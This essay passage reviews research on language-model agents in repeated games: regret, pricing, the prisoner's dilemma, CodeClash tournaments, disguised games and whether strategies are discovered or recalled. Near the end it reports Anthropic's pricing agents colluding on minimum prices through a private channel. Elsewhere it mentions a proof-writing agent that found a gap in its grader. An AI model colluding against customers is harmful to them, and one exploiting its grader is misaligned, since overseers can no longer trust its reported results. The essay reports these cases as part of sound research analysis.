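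$$q=\frac{A-c-BQ}{2B},$$

where $A$ is the price at zero output. The rivals affect how much the firm should produce, but not how strongly it should react to its own cost, which is what the figures of 0.887 and 0.521 measure. An agent could come close to equilibrium in either game by understanding the rules, without noticing that anyone else had changed.

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, also found that separating the model's judgement from the decision to change makes play steadier. They simulated commuters choosing routes, where a route gets slower as more people take it. When language models alone decided each day's route changes, traffic stayed unstable. When the model only named the routes it wanted to use more, and a formula shifted traffic towards them in ever smaller steps, traffic settled near equilibrium. Shrinking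 steps would calm almost any process, so this steadiness is weak evidence that the agents were responding well.

Old snapshots are also limited as test opponents because they can't learn from the test. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) replays 21 people's recorded games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that counts their habits. Each round spent testing a strategy gives the program more chances to recognise it, so the strategy's chance of winning can only stay the same or fall. A strategy that passes a long test may no longer work well by the time the agent adopts it.

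### Regret

Regret is a standard measure of how well a player adapts. Let $\ell_t(a)$ be what action $a$ would have cost in round $t$, and let $a_t$ be the action the player took. After $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a),$$

which is the player's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. Dynamic regret compares the player with the best action in each separate round instead:

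$$D_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_a\ell_t(a).$$

The difference between regret and dynamic regret matters for the first test. Suppose the hider in the toy house uses the cellar for ten games and then the attic for ten. A seeker that searches the cellar every time finds the hider ten times, and no other single room would have done better. Its regret is therefore zero, even though it failed to respond to the switch, while its dynamic regret is ten missed finds.

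Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured regret mainly in GPT-4 and other now-old models. In each round, the model read the full history of losses and gave a probability for each action. Researchers call a player "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In repeated games of 25 rounds, GPT-4's regret grew roughly as $t^{0.63}$ with two players, $t^{0.69}$ with three and $t^{0.80}$ with four, and was often lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms.

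This good record did not hold against an adversary that reacted to the model. After GPT-4 stated its probabilities for two actions, the adversary assigned a loss of 10 to the action GPT-4 favoured and 0 to the other. Over 25 rounds, GPT-4's regret grew slightly faster than the number of rounds, with an exponent of 1.13. Opponents in hide-and-seek lack this advantage because neither side sees the other's probabilities before acting. Still, later models had similar trouble against the adaptive programs in Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games.

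Park and colleagues also used a sequence in which the action with the lower loss alternated for a while and then stayed the same. With the full history, GPT-4 did better than it would have by repeating any single action. With only the running totals, it did much worse than the standard algorithms, presumably because totals, like the written note in the toy house, don't show when things changed.

### Newer models

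Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One model at a time sold configurable products to 24 simulated customers over about 80 rounds. Its competitors were three programs that raised their margins after winning a customer and lowered them after losing one. Regret was the difference between the model's profit and the most it could have earned, in hindsight, against the competitors' actual offers. Opus 4.6 at a high thinking setting had the lowest regret, at 32% of that maximum.

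This measure understates the regret of a strong seller, because such a seller forces the programs to cut their margins, which lowers the maximum profit available to it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recalculated that maximum using the median competing offer across all models. Among the top seven models, only the first two changed places.

Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed what they wanted without warning, while the other half stayed the same as controls. With the changed customers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's final win rate was 3.3 percentage points above its earlier peak. Opus 4.6, which had filed its offers under the heading "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE", ended 11.9 points below its own peak. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had learned fastest before the change, but each ended 19.2 points below its peak. The models recorded the losses in their notes within a few rounds, but those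 that failed to recover settled on one new explanation and kept adjusting it.

The customers changed but the competitors' rules did not, so this is evidence about adapting to a new situation and only indirectly about answering an opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) gives more direct evidence, using a two-action game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, the seeker wins a point for choosing the same action as the hider and loses one otherwise. The opponents are programs. The simplest learns how often the other player picks each action, and the more advanced ones also model how the other player learns. Because the researchers know the programs' rules, they can calculate an opponent's estimates of the other player at any moment and how likely it is to choose each action.

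GPT-5.4 was given recorded games and asked to predict and reply. Using its own estimate of what the opponent believed, it chose the best reply in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When it was given the correct belief, it did so in 96.3%. GPT-5.4 could evidently use information about an opponent, and its main difficulty was getting that information from the history. In a separate test on 24 games, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than making the same guess every time.

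The 54 decisions came from only six games, and a recorded opponent can't react to a new choice. Xie and colleagues also point out that with two actions, any forecast on the correct side of 50% leads to the correct reply, so an agent can improve its results without tracking its opponent at all accurately. This applies to every study that shows only that agents score better over time.

### Selection in the prisoner's dilemma

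A population can also change even if none of its members learns. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's-dilemma tournaments in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Six began with two copies each of ten classic programs, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. In the seventh, Gemini and OpenAI models and Claude 3 Haiku played against one learning program and a random player. After each move, the match had a known 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending.

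Each tournament had five phases, in which every agent played every other. Then the researchers adjusted the number of copies of each strategy. If strategy $i$ had $N_i$ copies and an average score per move of $F_i$, and $\bar F$ was the average over strategies, its next number of copies was

$$N_i' = N_i\left(\frac{F_i}{\bar F}\right)^2,$$

rounded and then adjusted to keep the population the same size. Because of the rounding, a strategy with two copies needs to score about 12% above average to gain a third. That may help explain why one tournament with a 25% chance of ending kept exactly the same population throughout.

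With a 75% chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2 copies to 4, 8, 17 and then 16, while GPT-4o mini died out after the second phase. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7%. Most of the population's shift toward defection came from making more copies of an agent that was already defecting, although from the outside the population seems to be learning not to cooperate.

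The two causes are easy to separate on paper. If strategy $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population and cooperates at rate $c_i$, and primes mark the next phase, the change in overall cooperation is

$$\sum_i (p_i'-p_i)\,c_i+\sum_i p_i'\,(c_i'-c_i).$$

The first sum is the effect of selection, and the second is the change in the agents' own play, which can happen without learning. Tit-for-tat, a program that copies its opponent's last move, cooperates less when it meets more defectors, even though its rule never changes.

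In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the population whenever selection removed it. Gemini cooperated after 11.0% of the moves in which an opponent had exploited it, up from 3.4% in the comparable tournament. They take this to mean that Gemini learned to forgive in a noisy environment. But the models had no memory beyond the current match, so Gemini couldn't have known that random players kept coming back. The difference more likely comes from the mix of opponents it faced, or from chance, since they ran each tournament only once.

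The models reacted to their opponents within a match. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 99.2% of the time after mutual cooperation, but only 3.4% of the time after an opponent had exploited it. About three quarters of the explanations in a coded sample referred to the opponent. But tit-for-tat responds just as sharply to the other player's moves, and a single unchanging rule could also produce Gemini's whole pattern. Gemini cooperated less in tournaments with shorter matches, but its prompt included the probability of ending, so it may have been responding to the rules rather than to its opponents.

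### The same agent against an unchanging opponent

Language models partly pass the first test. They react to an opponent's moves, learn its fixed habits and sometimes recover from an unannounced change. There is much weaker evidence that they adapt to opponents that revise their strategies in reply. Zhang and colleagues studied such opponents most directly, and their clearest result is that revising a strategy by reflection alone can make play worse.

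Agents don't always drift. GPT-4o bidders in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) were as far from optimal bidding in the last five of 15 rounds as in the first five, so they neither drifted nor learned. Agents can also improve when their opponents don't change. The stronger models that Wang and colleagues tested learned to beat programs with fixed patterns over 300 rounds, and a chart of those games alone could easily be mistaken for one side of an arms race.

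A control in which the same agent faces an unchanging opponent separates response from drift. Two copies of an agent start with the same strategy and memory. One plays an opponent that revises its strategy, and the other plays that opponent frozen at its starting strategy. Both copies then play the revised opponent. If the first copy does better, it has learned something from the opponent's change. If the two do equally well, the agent was getting better at the game in general or changing aimlessly, as it would have against the frozen opponent.

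*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses a simple form of this comparison in the prisoner's dilemma, with one opponent that never changes and another that switches strategy once. Language models adapted to the switch at moderate speed, and the best one adapted faster than ten human players. But a single scheduled switch is easier to handle than an opponent that keeps replying. The comparison also needs many runs with each opponent, because two identical copies of an agent will drift apart by chance even against the same opponent.

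## Are the strategies discovered or recalled?

The second test, whether the answers are new, is hard to apply to language models. The hide-and-seek network started from random weights, so it had no prior knowledge to recall. If a language model blocks a doorway with a box, an observer can't easily tell whether it discovered the strategy or recalled it from training text about barricades, sieges or the hide-and-seek experiment.

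The difficulty is most obvious in *AgentGarten* (2026), which replays hide-and-seek with pretrained models. The agents see the arena only through generated video. After each round they work out what went wrong and write the lessons into a playbook, which the next round's agents inherit and refine. Shelters and ramp use appeared within a few games. *AgentGarten* counts four rounds of learning, compared with millions for a similar reinforcement learner. In the original 2019 experiment, the seekers needed about 100 million episodes to start using ramps. But *AgentGarten* describes its agents as applying what they already knew about space and tools. The strategies it highlights are also the second and third of the original six phases, so the agents could have taken them from common sense or from an account of the original experiment.

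Accounts of the hide-and-seek experiment are easy to find, including two published in 2019 by OpenAI and Quanta Magazine. *AI Finds A Way* also describes the strategies, from the ramps to the box surfing, and adds that the first versions of the arena had no boundary, so the hiders ran away and always won. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes the test material. In hide-and-seek, the contamination could cover the whole sequence of strategies, including which one beats which.

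### Three grades of novelty

People mean at least three things when they call a strategy new. Suppose hiders controlled by a language model start locking the ramps away in round seven. The move is new to this match if no agent made it in rounds one to six. It is new relative to the starting code if neither the agents' original programs nor their instructions contain it. It is new relative to the training data if the model never read about it, either as a move in this game or in a form that carries over, such as a story about defenders who pull up the ladder.

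Researchers can check whether a strategy is new to the match by reading the log, and whether it was absent from the starting code by reading the prompt and some source files. To check whether it was in the training data, they would have to search an enormous body of text that AI companies seldom publish, and the idea may appear there in different words. So most studies establish only that a strategy is new to the match or absent from the starting code.

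The argument about recall in the prisoner's dilemma partly depends on these grades. Payne and Alloui-Cros give three reasons for thinking that the models in their tournaments reasoned rather than remembered. The models faced situations that no earlier tournament could have contained, each had its own style of play, and their written explanations tracked what the opponent was doing. The first reason shows that the matches were new, but rewarding cooperation and punishing defection are textbook strategies. The different styles could come from different training. The explanations are better evidence, since in some of them a model works out an opponent's pattern from its moves. But a model can also reason well when choosing among strategies it already knows, so good reasoning doesn't show that the strategy is new.

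### Tactics missing from the starting code

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed claim of novelty. Their game is maritime capture-the-flag, played for ten minutes by two teams of three on a field 160 metres by 80. A team scores by carrying the enemy's flag to one of its own corners. An agent can tag an opponent who enters its half, which puts the opponent out of play for a while. The researchers first trained policies with reinforcement learning, but these did no better than handwritten programs. So they had a language model improve the handwritten programs instead.

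Their method is a selection loop with a growing archive of opponents. Over 400 iterations, the model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini-2.5-Flash) receives complete strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, with their results against each opponent, and writes new versions. New champions join the archive, and the opponent that the current champion struggles with most counts double in the scoring. Likely champions also play 20 games against each opponent, because scores from three games barely correlated with scores from longer tests (rank correlation 0.11). With DeepSeek, the final programs won 61.7% of games against five opponents not used in the search. ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, two similar methods that don't add champions to the opponents, won 34.2% and 31.2%.

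Li and colleagues list six mechanisms that the starting programs lacked. One simulates the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 headings before choosing one. Another uses a weighted average of a manoeuvring enemy's recent acceleration to predict where it will go. A third stops an agent from changing roles deep in enemy territory or during a chase, and a fourth pulls the defensive line back as teammates drop out. The other two make smaller adjustments to how agents avoid threats and share out pursuits.

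The claim that these were absent from the starting code is mostly right but needs qualifying. The paper gives lookahead search and role auctions as examples of logic that the starting programs lacked, but one of the four handwritten programs it names already used an auction, and another used beam search, a form of lookahead. The appendix prints a fifth, much simpler program and says that all the experiments started from that one. Compared with it, reassigning roles at every step looks like an invention, but one of the four named programs already had some form of role assignment. The prompt also included tactical advice to use two attackers and one defender, switch lanes to avoid defenders, and have one agent draw the defenders away while another takes the flag.

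The training data almost certainly contained some of the parts. According to the paper, the search over headings adapts the Dynamic Window Approach, a collision-avoidance method for robots published in 1997. Weighted averages of recent values are a standard statistical tool. The combination may well be new, and it worked. At a 2026 competition, an evolved program came first in the hardware round-robin and third in simulation.

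It is much less clear that the opponents contributed to these tactics. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, in runs with Gemini, to see what each contributed. The full method had a combined score (a mixture of win rate and winning margin) of 0.521. The score was 0.450 without new champions among the opponents ($p = 0.084$), 0.424 without the extra weight on difficult opponents ($p = 0.160$), and 0.385 without the longer tests ($p = 0.002$). Removing all three gave 0.432 ($p = 0.020$), which is higher than the score after removing only the extra weight or only the longer tests.

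Each of these figures for a reduced method comes from a single run. In the main experiment, three runs of the full method with Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.108, about as large as the differences in question. The $p$-values compare win rates across the ten opponents, so a low value means that one final program is probably better than another, but it gives little evidence of how another run would turn out. The comparison also covers only scores, not tactics, so it can't rule out that the search over headings would have appeared just as readily against opponents that never changed.

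### Disguised games

Since outsiders can't search the training data, some experimenters try to make it less useful. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised noughts and crosses. In one version, two players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. The connection becomes visible when the numbers are in a square:

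$$\begin{matrix}2&7&6\\9&5&1\\4&3&8\end{matrix}$$

When the numbers 1 to 9 are arranged in a 3×3 magic square, every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and no other set of three does, so claiming 5 is the same move as taking the centre in tic-tac-toe. A harder version adds 5 to every number and makes the target 30. In another version, the players have to cross a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps.

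Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted how many of a model's moves a perfect player could have made, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also checked how often the summary of the model's reasoning named the original game. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Ordinary game: optimal moves | Numbers plus 5: optimal moves | Numbers plus 5: game named | River story: optimal moves | River story: game named |
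|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9% | 98.6% | 63.3% | 72.1% | 43.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 27.7% | 95.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 43.5% | 99.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% | 97.8% |

With the shifted numbers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries but played almost perfectly, and better than in the ordinary version. Rada and Lisý take results like this as a sign that the models work out their moves as they play. They also admit that the disguises don't cleanly separate reasoning from recall. A model that recognizes the disguised game can use whatever it remembers about it, and it may recognize the game without naming it.

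The river story lowered the scores of the two smaller models in the table by over 20 percentage points. This could mean that they could no longer use remembered positions, but the story also gave them more to translate. GPT-5.4 played no worse on the story, but it wrote an average of 3,588 tokens per move, compared with 807 on the ordinary game.

Changing a game's size can also make it less like textbook examples. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's choices with the best replies to the model's own stated beliefs about its opponent. The best replies would have earned more than the model's choices in 8.5% of trials when each player had two actions, and in 28.1% when each had three. The increase would make sense if some of the model's skill came from the small games in textbooks, but larger games are also harder.

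Researchers can disguise a known game to test whether a model plays it well without its name, but the disguise doesn't change the best strategy. To test for discovery, they need a game whose good strategies nobody has written down.

### An invented game

In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) built something closer to this. An agent has to open a set of locked doors within a limited number of actions. Each time it examines a door, it gets a shard of some type and the key to a random door, often a key it already has. Combining one particular pair of shard types makes a machine that produces the key to any door the agent chooses. The agent can also ignore the machine and keep examining doors until it has every key.

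With $n$ doors and $k$ keys still missing, an examination finds a missing key with probability $k/n$, so the next one takes $n/k$ examinations on average. Adding these up from $k=n$ down to $k=1$ gives

$$n\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1n\right).$$

Ten doors take about 29 examinations plus ten actions to open them, or about 39 actions in total. The agent gets 47, so it will often succeed without the machine. With the machine, each door needs only two actions, one to make the key and one to use it, but the agent first has to find out which shards to combine.

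The experimenters gave every object a new random letter in each episode, so a word like "machine" or "key" couldn't hint at the object's use. They had also tried nonsense words and random strings, but Claude Opus did best with single letters, solving 26 of 40 episodes without losing track of the objects. A disguise can evidently lower a model's score just by being confusing, which is another reason for caution about the river story.

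Ten models then played 180 episodes each. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the probability of success, $S$, into four parts:

$$S = C\,R\,E + G.$$

Here $C$ is the probability that the agent ever holds the right shards, $R$ the probability that it builds the machine if it holds them, $E$ the probability that it wins after building the machine, and $G$ the probability that it wins without building it.

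Larger models generally succeeded more often. But Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model built it less often than the 4-billion-weight one. The gap was entirely in $R$, meaning that the larger models had the parts but put them together less often.

This may be a sensible choice, since collecting keys by hand is the better plan in some of the settings. The result is better evidence of what models are inclined to try than of what they can find. That inclination still matters in an arms race, because a seeker that does tolerably well by running around the fort has little immediate reason to drag a box to a ramp. *Lomekwi* has no opponents to give models a reason to change their approach, so the larger models might build more if a rival with a machine kept reaching the doors first.

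Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues also point out that Voyager, the agent that stores its Minecraft skills as code, relied heavily on GPT-4's prior knowledge of the game's basics. A new player has to discover that zombies drop rotten flesh, but Voyager could look for a zombie as soon as it needed the flesh.

### When every agent has the same idea

An arms race needs an agent to try an unusual move, but agents that share a model tend to have the same ideas. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build a game together, 18 of 30 independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in another group was asked to make something impressive, over half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or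 a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

The same thing happened in a competitive game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication. The agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

A little arithmetic shows what this could cost an arms race. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of trying some odd but effective move in a given round. If 30 agents choose independently, the chance that at least one tries it is

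$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%.$$

If all 30 agents always make the same choice, the group's chance of trying the move in a given round is still 1%. Over fifty rounds, independent agents would almost certainly find the move, while the uniform group would have about a 39% chance, even if its choices in different rounds were independent. A selection loop can't make up for this lack of variety, because it can only keep moves that some agent has made. Reinforcement learning has less of this problem because its agents choose each push and turn partly at random, and over hundreds of millions of games some of those random actions are useful.

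Low variety also makes an agent easy to catch. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) includes a simple version of hide-and-seek, in which a model picks a hiding place each round and a seeker searches the place the model is most likely to have picked. With $n$ places, a hider that chooses uniformly at random escapes $(n-1)/n$ of the time, or about 85% in this experiment, while one that always picks the same place never escapes. As the title indicates, models were better at randomness before the training that turns them into assistants, so the frozen models that most experiments use may be worse suited to this game than their earlier versions.

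Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. In Donaghy and Rastogi's Core War experiment, a mixed group of models produced a wider range of programs than four copies of one model. But the easiest way to stage an arms race is to have copies of one model play each other, and they probably won't produce many surprising strategies.

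### What recall is good for

Defenders of language models can accept most of this and still deny that recall is a weakness. A model that can recall that ramps lead over walls doesn't need 100 million games to discover it. Without such recall, a long succession of strategies within tens of rounds may not be feasible.

They can also object to the demand that every part of a strategy be new, and argue that a combination is new if it does something its parts didn't do before. Box surfing combined climbing, grabbing and moving, all of which the seekers could already do, and people still count it as a new strategy. By the same standard, a 1997 robotics method adapted to capture-the-flag and combined with a new way of assigning roles can count as one too.

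Remembering facts about a game is also not enough to play it well. Connect Four is a familiar children's game, but in Rada and Lisý's tests, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten of their games against a search program, making about ten moves per game on average. In Core War, the warriors that Kumar and colleagues evolved did far better than those the same model wrote without a search, so testing added something the model couldn't produce from memory in a single attempt.

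This defence of recombination is good, but it works better for the early phases of hide-and-seek than for the fifth, surfing. People have long built barricades and climbed over them, so any large body of text will describe both. Surfing depended on an accidental quirk in one simulator's movement rule, and a model can recall it today only because reinforcement-learning agents happened to find it and people wrote about it. Nobody would have written about a different quirk in a new simulator, so language-model agents would have to notice it in play.

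The closest example of a frozen model discovering a strategy is probably the proof-writing agent that found a gap in its grader, though no opponent prompted the discovery. The tests that come closest to ruling out recall, such as *Lomekwi* with its invented rules, have no opponents. The capture-the-flag programs did face changing opponents, but the basic tactics of their game are common knowledge.

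## Does one strategy keep replacing another, or does the process stop?

A new strategy can successfully counter an opponent's and still be the last to emerge. Even the arms race in hide-and-seek probably ends after its sixth phase. For frozen models, the important questions are how many times one strategy replaces another before the process stops, and why it stops.

### Four ways to stop

Two bakers sell the same loaf to 100 customers. Each customer buys one loaf a day from whichever baker is cheaper and will pay at most 20. A loaf costs 10 to make, and prices are whole numbers. If their prices are equal, each baker sells 50 loaves a day. The bakers take turns changing their prices.

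If both bakers start at 20 and one cuts to 19, that baker sells all 100 loaves and earns 900 a day instead of 500. The other then cuts to 18, and they keep undercutting each other. They reach an equilibrium by the time both charge 11. Each then earns 50 a day and can't earn more by changing only their own price, since a baker who charges 10 makes no profit and one who charges 12 sells no loaves.

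The same price war becomes a cycle if the bakers have small ovens. Suppose each can make only 60 loaves, so the one charging more still sells to the 40 customers the other can't serve. If one baker charges 18, the other earns 60 × 7 = 420 by undercutting to 17. If one charges 17, the other would earn only 360 by undercutting to 16, but 40 × 10 = 400 by going back up to 20. Prices therefore repeat the sequence 20, 19, 18, 17 forever.

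The bakers can also forget earlier lessons. One starts opening at six, and the other writes "open at six" on the only card by the till. When the first baker starts delivering, the other wipes the card and writes "deliver". After a while nobody at the second bakery remembers to open early, and the first can win back the morning trade by doing so. Unlike the prices in the cycle, early opening and delivery don't beat each other, so a second card would have been enough to keep both lessons.

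Lastly, the bakers can agree not to compete and leave the price at 20. Either could earn 900 instead of 500 for one day by cutting its price, but both expect a price war to follow. This looks like the equilibrium because the price stops moving in both cases, but here it stays at 20 instead of 11.

Even after agents reach an equilibrium, newcomers can apparently restart the process if there are enough of them. In *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (2024), groups of language-model agents settled on a shared convention just by interacting with one another. A minority that stuck to a different convention could overturn the shared one, but only above a critical size.

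### Fifteen rounds of CodeClash

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind *MAGE*), in *CodeClash*, had eight language models write programs that compete with each other. Two models play each other in a tournament of 15 rounds. In each round, a model gets up to 30 turns to edit its codebase, the folder of files that contains its program, by typing commands into a terminal. The arena then plays the two programs against each other, usually 1,000 times, and the program with the better score wins the round. Before the next round, the arena copies the game logs into both codebases.

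In CodeClash, a model starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. It has the logs and whatever it left in its codebase, such as notes, tests or scripts for analysing games. The prompt also lists a folder with the history of the model's edits, so it may have that too. It can't see its rival's code. CodeClash tests written memory without a selection loop, because the arena plays the latest program even if the previous one was better. The model can test a new version before the round ends, but it doesn't have to.

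There are six arenas:

| Arena | What the program does | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | Steers a snake that has to survive on a grid | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Core War | Fights another program in shared memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Halite | Collects resources and takes territory | o3 |
| Poker | Plays no-limit Texas Hold'em | GPT-5 |
| RoboCode | Drives and aims a tank | GPT-5 |
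| RobotRumble | Commands a team of robots on a grid | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The other five models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok Code Fast 1 and Qwen3 Coder. Each pair played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. At 1,000 games per round, that is about 25 million games in total but only 15,000 in any one tournament. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the highest share of its tournaments, 69.9%.

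Claude Sonnet 4.5 won more often in the later rounds of the 15-round tournaments, and GPT-5 won less often. But these win rates don't show whether a model's gains came from countering a rival's strategy or from getting better at the game in general.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds, but fewer than a third of those right after a loss. o3's win rate fell from 65% overall to 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues say this suggests that the models can't reconsider a strategy or adapt to an opponent.

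Some of the drop in win rate after a loss comes from differences between match-ups, so the whole drop can't be treated as a failure to respond. A program that never changes could win 95% of rounds in seven out of ten match-ups and 10% in the other three. It would win about 70% of its rounds overall, but only 20% of those that follow a loss, because most of its losses come in the match-ups where it is weak. Win rates after a loss therefore don't show how strongly the models responded to losing, though they are consistent with a contest in which the stronger side usually keeps winning.

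The edits also got smaller. In early rounds, models mostly added substantial new behaviour to their programs. Later they made more small fixes and parameter changes, and in more rounds they made no meaningful change. This is fairly direct evidence that the process was slowing down, although a program can also need less work because it has become good.

Yang and colleagues see more creativity in the code. For each model, they compared the ten BattleSnake programs it had written by a given round against a given opponent. The average similarity of GPT-5's programs fell from 0.41 in round 1 to 0.16 in round 15, and other models' programs diverged too. But repeatedly editing ten programs separately will make them diverge anyway. Similarity also depended less on the opponent than on the model, which one would not expect if the programs were diverging in response to particular opponents.

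### Full logs, poor notes

The models had more information than they used. The logs from one tournament take up gigabytes and often show exactly how a program lost, but most models only read the first lines of a log or calculated their latest win rate.

To measure this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the record of each editing session. Three of the researchers checked 100 records by hand, and their majority judgment matched GPT-5's in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the question. For every model except the two Claude Sonnets, more than 65% of rounds contained edits unsupported by the model's own analysis or tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost in 17% of rounds on average, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. It tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each in about 20%.

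An agent can do well in tournaments without careful analysis. o3 had the third-highest rating overall, even though it made unjustified edits in almost 80% of its rounds and did very little testing. A good first program may count for more than later revisions.

The codebases, which were the models' only long-term memory, got steadily messier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created over 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them again after the round in which it made them. In one BattleSnake tournament it ended up with 52 files, including 13 with names starting with "analyze_", most of which did the same job on different logs. A model that writes a new analysis script every round retains little of what it learned from the earlier ones, even though it still has the files. Human programmers usually stop adding files once a project has taken shape, but here the number rose almost linearly.

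### Seeing the rival's code

In a further test, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a copy of their rival's code from the previous round. The test used Core War according to the paper's main text, but Halite according to its appendix. Halite seems more likely, because GPT-5 did best, as it does among these three models in Halite but not in Core War.

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code |
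|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that read its rivals' programs the least gained the most. With ten tournaments per pair, the changes may be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading a rival's program helped any model beat it. This is evidence against the idea that a frozen model's main limitation is a lack of information about its opponent.

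### Climbing a ladder of human programs

Yang and colleagues also ranked human-written programs from weakest to strongest, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and had models work their way up. A model starts with the weakest program as its own code and plays seven rounds against each opponent. It advances if it wins enough of them, including the last, and it takes its codebase along. The best of five runs ended here:

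| Model | RobotRumble, of 58 | Core War, of 264 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 233 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 205 |

These results do not fit well with the claim in the paper's abstract that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. That claim seems to rest on one model and one opponent. According to a summary of *CodeClash*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won none of 150 rounds against a human-written RobotRumble program. But GPT-5 mini got past all but one of the programs on the RobotRumble ladder.

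The order of the models is also odd. For these four models, it is nearly the reverse of the main ranking, though Yang and colleagues call the two broadly consistent. In Core War, GPT-5 mini had the lowest rating of all eight models against other models but climbed highest against human programs. Luck may explain part of this, since a single lost final round ends a run. Beating a long series of fixed opponents may also take a different skill from beating one that keeps changing.

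The ladder shows that a frozen model can keep a codebase competitive for 1,820 rounds, with seven rounds against each of 260 opponents. But a researcher chose their order, so the ladder is an ordinary curriculum, and one good program may have beaten dozens of opponents without changing strategy.

Newer models may do better, but there is little evidence. A copy of the *CodeClash* leaderboard lists only the same eight models, all from 2025. In *LLM Skirmish*, a later tournament in which models write programs for a real-time strategy game, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of 100 matches. The tournament ranks the models but doesn't show how their strategies changed. Snorkel AI runs a benchmark of how code quality declines as a model keeps extending a project. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 lead it, with scores of 0.56 to 0.70 for "erosion", a measure of bloat. Untidy code evidently remains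 a problem, although that benchmark has no opponents and its scale can't be compared with the file counts in *CodeClash*.

### Sellers who stopped competing

Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game much like the bakers'. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once. In round 1 an agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

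Such an agreement gets harder to keep as the number of sellers grows. Say that $n$ sellers share a total profit of $\Pi$ per round, and that each values the next round at $\delta$ times the current one. A seller who keeps to the agreement earns $\Pi/n$ in every round. One who undercuts the others takes nearly all of $\Pi$ once, and then nothing if a price war follows. Keeping to the agreement pays if

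$$\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \Pi, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge 1-\frac1n.$$

Three sellers need to value the next round at two thirds of the current one or more, and eight sellers at seven eighths.

The agents also matched prices to the penny when they had no private messages and could see only a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove it, because fierce competition also drives identical sellers to the same price, just above cost. As with the bakers, whether this is collusion depends on how high the matched price was, which Anthropic's description of the game doesn't include.

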